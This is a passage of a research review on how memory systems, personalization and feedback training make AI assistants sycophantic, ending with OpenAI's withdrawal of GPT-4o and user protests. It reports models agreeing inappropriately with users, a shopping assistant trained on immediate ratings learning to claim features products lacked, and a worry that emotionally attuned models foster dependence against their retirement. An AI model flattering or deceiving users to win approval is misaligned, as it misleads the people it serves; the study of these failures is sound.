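Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled the input more tightly. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models, varying the material placed before each message. Their grader measured inappropriate agreement, taking into account whether a claim deserved agreement.

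| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
| --- | --- |
| One-paragraph profile of the same person | +6.97 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
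| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 points |

The matching profile raised the rate in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A stranger's profile did little, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the person who makes the claim. The effect was weaker when the profile was further from the message. Adding the profile raised the rate by 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when the two were separated by about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of technical conversation, roughly the length of the students' two-week histories. So a system that inserts notes right before each message would probably produce more agreement than one that lists them once at the start of a long conversation.

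The seven-point figure is an average over many kinds of claim. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. This suggests that Nadia's manner on a given night could matter more than her stored profile.

### What extraction leaves out

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) investigated which part of a memory system makes models more sycophantic. Their benchmark, MIST, uses 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality that have accepted answers. For each question, a simulated user expresses a plausible misconception to an assistant or, for the moral questions, a principle that would excuse the wrong action. The tested model then answers the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes made from the conversation by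 one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that were right without history but switched to the user's wrong option.

The rate was far higher when the models had notes summarising the conversation than when they had the full conversation. For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, it was 5.7% with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's notes, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. On science questions, though, it stayed below 4% throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

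Further tests point to the extraction step. With the same bare prompt, the rate on moral questions was 27.7% for extracted notes and 12.6% for the full conversation. Presentation also mattered, as the full conversation's rate was 21.4% when the prompt introduced it as a set of memories. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, nearly all from the user's side, so the rate was similar whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which kept more of what the assistant had said, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. A system like Mem0 would discard the assistant's reminder to Nadia that it has heard only one side.

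*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines the later steps with 1,700 test items covering three forms of over-personalisation: bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, giving her much the same answer to different questions, and siding with her too readily. Scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1% when models had a memory system. Part of this drop is automatic, because a model without memory has no personal facts to bring up. The items on moral and social dilemmas allow a fairer comparison, and on those GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 for resisting the user's side without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with it.

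The memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions. Relative to length, the models also gave the notes more than twice as much attention (the weight a network puts on each part of its input) as the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes an answer, but this pattern would help explain why a line about Nadia's former partner could influence advice about her job.

### Fixes and their costs

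All of these teams tried to reduce the problem, except the two that worked with full histories and profiles. Most of the fixes also made useful memories less useful.

| Fix | Tested by | Effect on sycophancy or misuse | Effect on useful memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the model that notes may be mere opinions | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall 73.6% → 75.2% |
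| Replace notes with a summary of both sides | Bensal and colleagues | 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | Xiang and colleagues | Up to 31.6% better when notes conflict with evidence | 13% to 21% worse |
| Insert only notes very similar to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 88% → 14% | Failures to use a helpful note 20% → 97% |
| Filter or condense notes after retrieval | Hu and colleagues | Up to 20% better | Up to 8.5% worse |
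| Forbid saving the claim | Mao and colleagues | 35.3% → 29.3% | Not measured |

The summary has the best results, which supports the view that the harm comes from how systems extract notes rather than from memory itself. It isn't ready for use, because it has no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one. When a system extracts notes from the assistant's replies, it tends to record the assistant's correction as something the user believes, so Nadia's notes might include both that she blames her former partner entirely and that she doubts her own account. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made the results worse in tests by Xiang and colleagues.

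Users can also ask the assistant to correct or delete a note, which worked better in experiments by Mao and colleagues than taking the claim back in conversation. After two such requests, the assistant relied on the claim about as little as in runs that saved nothing, but roughly three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

### How much of this applies to real users?

Much of this evidence comes from tests built to make models fail. *PersistBench* reports the most alarming figure, a median sycophancy failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find the combinations of notes and questions most likely to cause failure, and counted a model as failing if any of its three replies failed. The figure shows that nearly every model has the weakness, but not how often users run into it.

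The users in most of these studies are also invented. When Bensal and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of the study's conversations, most raters found 76% of the moral ones at least partly realistic, compared with 94% of real chats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their study a stress test because real notes may be sparse or wrong. Jain and colleagues studied real students, but only 38 of them, and had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't give outside developers access to their chatbots' memory. None of these studies tested a model using real notes about an attached user to answer that user's own question.

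GPT 5.1 showed no clear effect from either histories or profiles, so memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable. The most direct counter-evidence is Kelley and Riedl's (2026) *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, which scored emotional validation separately from whether a model accepts the user's framing of a problem. Personalisation increased validation in every setting. It also made models give way more in debates, but it left their independence unchanged in moral judgments and increased it when users asked for personal advice.

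That is hard to reconcile with the rise that Jain and colleagues found, since both studies used conflicts from the same Reddit forum. Differences in the models, profiles or scoring could explain this. If Kelley and Riedl are right about advice, notes about Nadia would make the assistant warmer toward her and a little more willing to question her story. Memory probably makes many models more agreeable in some conditions, but the size of the effect varies too much with the model and the design of the memory for a single figure to describe it.

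### Memory in the service of care

A model that remembers what Nadia said in March can be more useful to her in June, as a friend can be more useful than a stranger. She may have told the assistant in the first week that she wanted to get through the breakup without turning bitter, or that she regretted a message she sent at two in the morning. If she asks for help with a similar message, a model with those notes could remind her that she regretted the last one, instead of working only from the new request.

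Some results show that memory can work this way. When the simulated user in MIST held the correct view, notes led GPT-5.2 to correct 72% to 87% of its initially wrong moral answers. When the user admitted a mistake during the conversation, the rate of sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. So if Nadia says one night that she was unfair to him, memory can carry that forward too. These results don't amount to evidence of care, because the model follows the stored view whether that view is right or wrong.

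Memory systems also often fail to register that a user has changed. Xiang and colleagues tested cases in which a user's preference had changed since an earlier conversation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the outdated preference 16% of the time when it could read the full dialogue, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with another system, LightMem. If Nadia has stopped blaming her former partner, a model relying on old notes about her may respond as if she still does. A considered aim can also go out of date, and holding her to it would be the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn of when a person's earlier self decides everything.

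None of these studies tests the case that matters most for caring about a user, where a goal or regret stored in memory conflicts with what the user wants now. The tests of useful memory mostly check whether a model recalls a fact or tailors a recommendation to the user's taste.

### When remembered conversations become training data

Memory doesn't change a model's weights by itself, but it can affect them if a company trains on conversations that memory has shaped. For example, a stored note could make a reply more agreeable, leading Nadia to give it a thumbs up, and the company could then use the conversation to train its next model. It is plausible that Nadia would prefer the more agreeable reply. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 people in which participants consistently preferred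 assistants that shared their opinions and thought them more trustworthy.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much training amplifies memory's effect. If raters prefer agreement 55 to 45 and β is 5, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 41%. If a profile first raises the rate from 20% to 27%, about the average effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, the same training raises it to 50%. Training therefore widens the gap due to memory from seven points to nearly ten, a modest amplification.

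Whether the company keeps the notes in the training data may matter more. If it does, the model can learn to agree when notes like Nadia's are present, as the models did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If it removes them, perhaps for privacy, the agreeable reply looks like a good answer to her message alone, and the model may learn to give such replies even to people who have no notes.

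No published study appears to have measured the whole loop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined preference data and profiles, but only separately. Williams and colleagues came closest. They trained a model on simulated users' ratings with notes in the input, but they supplied the notes instead of having the model write them. In a real product, each new version of the model may also help decide what to remember. The assistants that Mao and colleagues tested saved a user's claim in 68.6% of the runs in which they agreed to remember or apply it. Training that makes a model more agreeable could therefore also make it save more of the user's claims, which the next version would then read.

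## Can users' feedback be collected and used so that it teaches care?

When Nadia gives a thumbs up at midnight, she is rating advice she hasn't yet acted on. One remedy is to ask for her rating later, once she knows how the advice worked out.

### Judging after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that anyone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making people too optimistic. They define the real worth of the advice as the total value of what happens once the person acts:

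U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the person does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good the step is for her. The factor γ gives later steps less weight. An immediate rating reflects her guess at U, but if she rates in hindsight, the rating reflects some of U itself.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and some people would suffer from bad advice in the meantime. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate customers who question a shopping assistant about three products, choose one or none, and learn whether the purchase meets a requirement such as an 8K screen. Each simulated customer says which of two assistants served her better only after learning the outcome. The simulation can improve the incentive even if it contains errors, because it works out the result of a purchase without using the assistant's sales talk.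 Overselling therefore doesn't earn the assistant a better rating.

When the simulated customers rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with a small Llama 3 model trained in one of the two ways.

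| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one at the lowest price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the item. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought.

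This is strong evidence for delaying the judgment when the outcome is a checkable fact. Nadia's case is harder because, if the assistant advises her to send back her former partner's letters unopened, a simulator has to invent the next three months of her life. If the simulator wrongly predicted that a clean break always brings relief, the assistant would learn to recommend clean breaks.

The formula also has only one θ, so it assumes that her preferences stay the same. Feedback given in hindsight can correct a false forecast, but it can't correct for a change in the person giving it, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

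Whether people come back is one delayed signal that companies already have. Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day share of thumbs up was ten points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week, while those whose share of thumbs down was ten points higher had 7% lower odds. They list retention as a signal to explore, but warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from single replies.

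Retention is a delayed signal, but it doesn't measure benefit. Suppose one assistant helps 40 of 100 newly single users recover, and another helps only 20 of 100. Those who recover stop using the assistant, and each assistant also annoys ten others into leaving. The better assistant retains 50% of its users and the worse one 70%. A company would learn more by asking people, including those who had left, a month later whether the advice had turned out well. Many wouldn't answer, though, and those who did might not be typical.

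### Choosing different judges

A company could also ask independent raters, who don't share Nadia's stake in the answer but also don't know what she knows about her own life. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters would produce less sycophantic reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative pools of annotators and more varied samples of conversations, partly because raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement. Neither team has trained a model to test its suggestion. A broader panel would correct for one group's narrow taste, but not for a preference for agreement that most people share.

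Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose checking how ratings divide between valid and invalid claims, and reweighting them before training. Suppose that agreement wins 60% of comparisons when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong, and that four in five claims are valid. A reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones learns from the overall rate, at which agreement wins 57% of comparisons. With the starting model agreeing 20% of the time and an optimisation pressure β of 5, as in the earlier examples, training raises agreement to 51%. If the company gives valid and invalid claims equal weight, agreement wins 52.5% of comparisons and training raises agreement to only 29%. However, reweighting also makes the model agree less often with people who are right.

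Reweighting also relies on raters preferring correction when a claim is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims even more than with valid factual ones, so giving the invalid claims extra weight would strengthen the preference for agreement. The company would have to discount the votes that endorsed those claims, overruling users based on someone else's judgment of who was right. This is easy to defend for a factual error, but harder for Nadia's claim that her former partner was wholly to blame, because the person labelling it has also heard only her side.

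### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues would leave the ratings alone and correct the reward instead. If A is 1 when a reply endorses the user's stance and 0 otherwise, the reward on messages with a false stance becomes:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ A(x, y)

λ = max( 0, (1/β) ln( m_1 / m_0 ) )

Here m_1 is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m_0 is the same average over its other replies. If agreeing replies have no advantage by this measure, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model did, this correction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

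In the example with two possible replies, a 55 to 45 preference gives agreement a lead of 0.20 points. The formula sets λ to 0.20, which cancels the lead, so the model's rate of agreement stays at 20% after training instead of rising to 41%. But the correction only prevents an increase. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in their small models was there before preference training, and a λ set this way would leave it in place. Reducing agreement to 5% in the example would take a λ of about 0.51.

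The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest another language model, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and they warn that training may exploit the detector's errors. Suppose a quarter of the agreeing replies (5% of all replies) endorse Nadia's story only by leaving things out, and the detector misses them. With λ at 0.20, open agreement falls from 15% to 14% of replies, but agreement by omission rises from 5% to 13%. The company would measure an improvement even though total agreement rose from 20% to 26%.

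The penalty applies only when the user's stance is false, so something also has to judge whether it is false. If a company skipped that step and penalised all agreement, the model would become reluctant to agree with a user who says that a year of lying was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their λ in training. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several replies. It is still unknown whether the smallest correction preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder penalty.

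*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes penalising a different quantity, the similarity between the emotion in the user's message and the emotion in the reply. The penalty applies only above a threshold, so that the model has no reason to become hostile. Emotional similarity seems to be the wrong target, because the penalty could apply to a reply that expressed sadness at Nadia's grief but not to a calm one that endorsed her judgment of her former partner.

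### Written principles and AI judges

If agreement comes from human raters, a company could replace them with a language model that scores replies against written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports such methods, because explicit rules need not inherit the raters' bias. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that rules can easily acquire a bias of their own.

Researchers started from 3,602 values in real conversations with an AI and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Without mentioning sycophancy, they then asked a Claude model to write a grading rubric for each value. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position" and rewarded those that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections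 even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on this rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, and those trained for the opposites in 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 points. Training with a neutral judge resulted in inappropriate agreement in 37.89% of cases. The average gap was 1.66 points halfway through training and was still growing when training stopped. For supportiveness alone, the final gap was 5.98 points.

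This is a small effect in one small model, and the researchers had picked the values to find it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps were positive and others negative. The result shows that a well-meant word like "supportive" can become an instruction to agree when somebody spells it out as grading criteria, but it doesn't show that AI judges generally teach flattery. Discouraging kindness isn't a dependable fix either. Of the 20 models trained on the opposite of a value, only the one trained against empathy agreed at least as much as the neutral average.

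Written rules are easier to check and correct than ratings. Anyone who reads the rubric for social harmony can find the phrase that expresses an objectionable preference and delete it, whereas the same preference could stay hidden among millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A fixed rubric may also suit one stage of a relationship and fail at another. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a person may need reassurance at first, then understanding, and later practical guidance, but that most training for empathy keeps the same priorities throughout. In her first week, Nadia might be better off with comfort than with an account of what her former partner might say. By the third month, the account might help her more. A judge that sees one reply at a time also needs enough of the history to tell which stage she has reached.

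### A reward model for each user

The remedies so far still produce one model for everyone. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, instead give the reward model an extra input z, a list of numbers that describes the user:

P(A beats B for this user) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

A second network, the encoder, takes a few of the user's earlier choices and estimates a range of likely values for z. Training adjusts both networks so that together they predict the user's other choices. A penalty keeps the estimate of z close to a standard starting distribution unless the user's choices are evidence for a different one.

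To test this, the researchers simulated one user who always chose the more helpful reply and another who always chose the more honest one, and kept only the pairs of replies on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 2 predicted 47% of the choices correctly, while the personal one predicted 76%. The ordinary model was bound to do badly because it had to make the same prediction for both users. With four types of user and a smaller model, personalizing raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%. In the language experiments, the researchers tested the reward model's predictions but didn't train an assistant on them.

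Because the two users disagreed on every pair, the one who valued helpfulness always chose the less honest reply. A reward model that fits this user well has learned to score the less honest reply higher. Similarly, a personal reward model would keep Nadia's taste for agreement from affecting her neighbour's assistant, but her own assistant would still cater to it.

This is why Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues want personalization to stay within limits that the user can't change. One way to build such limits into the reward would be to add a personal part to a shared one:

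total reward = r_shared(x, y) + w r_user(x, y, z)

If r_user were trained only on pairs of replies that reach the same conclusion in different ways, Nadia could teach the assistant to be gentle or brisk, brief or talkative, but not to find her former partner guilty. This works only if a model can change its tone without changing its judgment.

### Does training for warmth damage candour?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 of people's conversations with ChatGPT to sound warmer without changing their meaning. After training on the rewritten replies, the models answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

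The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above this average.) The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
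| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 points |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 points |

Sadness increased the damage, but expressions of closeness to the model made no clear difference. Nadia's grief would therefore have mattered more than her attachment in these tests. But the tests represented attachment only with a sentence added to a quiz question, not with a relationship of several months.

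To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this explanation. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on versions of a larger set of similar conversations, including one that kept the original replies. That version did at least as much damage as the warm one. On a test of common misconceptions, for instance, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They concluded that the models got worse mainly because long chats differ from the short factual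 questions in the tests.

The two results are compatible if small models lose accuracy from almost any such training while larger ones lose it mainly from training for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm training with cold training on larger models, and their small Llama was the only model that also got worse at a test of general knowledge. However, a cold, direct style may itself improve accuracy. In that case their comparison overstates the harm from warmth, though neither paper shows that training for warmth is harmless.

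### Training both together

Shi and colleagues also came closest to training warmth and candour together. They built 4,803 examples whose tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where the user pressed a view, and warm for emotional support. They compared these with a set of examples that were all warm. Each cell below gives the score before training, after training on warm replies only, and after training on replies with the adapted tone.

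| Model | Resists the user's opinion | Honesty under pressure | Quality of counselling replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% / 3.7% / 9.6% | 0.50 / 0.27 / 0.42 | 3.47 / 3.61 / 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.4% / 6.4% / 7.9% | 0.31 / 0.22 / 0.51 | 3.95 / 3.56 / 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3% / 5.6% / 5.6% | 0.68 / 0.55 / 0.62 | 3.55 / 3.64 / 3.58 |

Every model was more honest when its tone was adapted than when it was constantly warm, so a company can give a model a warm personality without losing as much honesty. But no model improved on all three measures from its starting point, and even the best went along with the user's opinion on more than 90% of the test questions. The researchers also assigned each example a tone based on its source, and a message like Nadia's, which needs warmth for the grief and firmness about the accusation, fits none of the categories.

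Emotion in a message didn't always make these models more likely to agree with the user. When the researchers added angry, sad, happy or desperate remarks to questions, all six tested versions of Llama and DeepSeek became more honest under pressure, but five of the six gave worse medical answers. The untrained Llama sometimes responded to a distressed person's medical question by referring her to crisis support, which is also a failure of care.

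Telling a model to be accurate isn't enough either. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over ten turns. The models tended to give in. When told to put accuracy first, they tended instead to become cold and dismissive, which the researchers call the paternalism trap. In September 2026, the researchers wrote that nobody had yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training.

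Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both qualities at once, and training on the kind of warm but honest disagreement that skilled therapists practise. How the two scores are combined would matter. Suppose one reply scores 1 for acknowledging Nadia's feelings and 0.2 for sound judgment, while another scores 0.6 on both. Averaging gives each reply 0.6, so kindness can make up for poor judgment. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the first reply gets 0.2 and the second still gets 0.6.

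Shi and colleagues leave a joint reward to future work. In one preliminary run, they rewarded a model for empathy but not for correctness, and its empathy rose while its honesty and factual recall fell. So no one has yet shown that training can make a model both warmer and more candid in conversations like Nadia's. The results don't rule it out, since nearly all of them come from training models to imitate rewritten replies, and the attempts to adapt tone used only small models.

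### Using ratings to find failures

Users' ratings can also be useful without becoming a reward. Han and colleagues, for example, propose a release check based on Meta's predictor of hearts. But a release check is still a form of selection. If a company trains ten versions and ships the one that gets the most hearts, it is choosing by users' approval, as if it had picked among ten replies. A purely diagnostic system would use ratings only to decide which conversations people examine, and would rely on other evidence to decide which version ships.

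Ratings may also be more informative when nobody trains on them. In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings correlated with the true value of their choices when the assistant had been trained on hindsight, but found no detectable correlation when it had been trained on immediate ratings. This is one experiment with about 100 people per assistant, but the result would be expected if training on immediate ratings teaches a model to win approval without deserving it.

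Comparing users' ratings with an AI judge's helps a company choose which conversations to review. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about one Claude conversation in 1,300, so a reviewer who read 1,300 at random would expect to find one. If the reviewer instead read 1,300 conversations in which the user gave a thumbs up but an AI judge questioned the rating, and one in 20 of these had the problem, the reviewer would expect to find 65.

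Reviewers should read conversations that got a thumbs up as carefully as those that got a thumbs down. People complain about refusals and curt answers, but someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain. If reviewers read only the conversations that users disliked, they would mostly learn how to make the assistant more pleasant. If hearts on conversations about relationships rise suddenly just after an update, the company should read those conversations before treating the rise as an improvement.

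Reviewers can then use what they find to write better replies or build new tests. Pulipaka and colleagues loosely based their test conversations on real forum questions, but invented new people and facts for each one. A company could do the same with flagged chats, to keep the details of Nadia's breakup out of its tests.

This approach is slower than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it again relies on the judgment of a few people who don't know Nadia's life as she does. It also requires somebody to read private conversations, which users would have to agree to. A reviewer who reads single conversations would miss harms that build up over months, such as Nadia losing touch with her sister. No published study appears to compare this approach with training directly on ratings.

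## Who should decide when attached users and developers disagree?

No matter how a company collects feedback, someone has to decide which users' wishes its model will serve. OpenAI made that decision publicly when it withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period and that old GPT-4o chats reopened in GPT-5. Altman gave way to protests on 8 August.

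| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | To spare users from choosing between models |
| 8–12 August 2025 | Promised to bring GPT-4o back, then restored it for paying users | Some needed more time to switch or preferred its warmth |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that sensitive chats could switch to another model, even if the user had picked GPT-4o | Safety |
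| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement | Only 0.1% of users chose it each day, and newer models had improved |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | As announced |

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal of GPT-4o, but users got 15 days. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reported that only paying users could select the restored model, so users without a subscription had gained nothing from the protests.

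The 0.1% in the OpenAI (2026) announcement still represents many people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000 people, though the number of daily users is lower. Protesters also disputed what the figure meant. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a petition in which they objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If a model is hard to access, low use doesn't show that few people wanted it.

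The announcement did not give safety as a reason for the retirement. Yet OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Small (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that the company faced several wrongful-death suits that mentioned the model. Outsiders can't tell how much these concerns influenced the decision.

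According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1, among other models, but OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. Users who had switched to GPT-5.1 because it felt similar to GPT-4o had to switch again.

### What the protesters wanted

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts complaining of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but showed no clear difference in the language of grief or betrayal. This suggests that the way OpenAI withdrew the model was a separate grievance from losing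 it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Users made a specific demand in 27,560 of these posts. In 46% of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. In about 21%, they opposed changes to how the model behaved while it was still in service, such as the switching of sensitive chats. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

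The order of the top two demands is uncertain because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability for users' reasons but not for their demands. Both studies also describe a vocal minority, since the posts came from 381 accounts in Lai's sample and 6,270 in Wu's.

The protesters' requests became more modest over time. They first asked for the model back, and in February 2026 some asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights for non-commercial research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked for an open licence or, failing that, a promise not to delete the weights. 量子位 counted 23,930 signatures on the main petition in October 2026 but only 472 on the February one, and reported that OpenAI had not responded to these demands.

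In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights means the company can reverse a decision to retire a model, though it does not by itself give users access.

### Grief after a change of personality

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied how such changes affect users by analyzing 54,861 Reddit posts from Replika and ChatGPT communities (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). They compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each chatbot. Replika's update, in February 2023, removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. ChatGPT's update was the launch of GPT-5.

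| Finding | Replika | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users in both communities expressed more sadness and anger about loss, and wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but sees the danger that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

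The ChatGPT figures are harder to interpret than Replika's. People also complained about GPT-5's usage limits and less predictable answers, so grief doesn't explain all of the 13-point rise in negative posts. The mental health figures are based on counts of words such as "depressed", not clinical assessments, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably heavier users than most. Because the study had no comparison group, it also can't separate the effects of the update from those of other events that month. The study is good evidence that some users felt a real loss, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

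The study doesn't show whether the old behaviour was good for anyone. If Nadia's assistant stopped agreeing that her former partner was wholly to blame, she might grieve as she would for a friend, whether the assistant had been helping or flattering her.

### Four claims to authority

The authority to decide could lie with attached users, with all users equally, with developers, or with outside rules that bind developers.

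Attached users have a claim because they bear the loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credits GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI's staff could not have known that from usage figures. But families who blame the model for a death have also borne a loss and want the opposite, so a principle that gives authority to whoever suffers most has to count them too.

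*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If attached users could veto changes, a company could protect a model by making people more dependent on it. Their opposition doesn't prove manipulation, though, since people also object to losing a good doctor. Users' attachment is therefore a reason to give them notice, time to say goodbye and perhaps continued access, but a much weaker reason to let their ratings set the next model's values.

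The case for giving all users equal authority is strongest in pooled training, where Nadia's taste for agreement can change the answers her neighbour gets. An equal vote would limit that influence, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 would lose 100 if a model were retired, and the other 999 would each gain 0.05 from a simpler product. The vote would be 999 to 1 for retirement, although the loss is about twice the total gain. Keeping GPT-4o as an option would also have imposed nobody's taste on anyone else, so the argument from equality gives little reason to retire it. People who are discussed in conversations but don't take part, such as Nadia's former partner, would have no vote.

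Developers can argue that they must decide because they are held responsible for harm. Courts can hold OpenAI liable for what its model tells a vulnerable user, but nobody will sue the people who signed a petition. Developers can also compare many users, while Nadia sees only her own conversations. However, a company that claims the decision because it is responsible for harm should give harm as its reason, and OpenAI's announcement mostly cited usage. The argument also assumes that a company is held responsible for all the harm it causes. A lawsuit is possible after a death, but unlikely over a friendship that faded while someone talked to an assistant every night.

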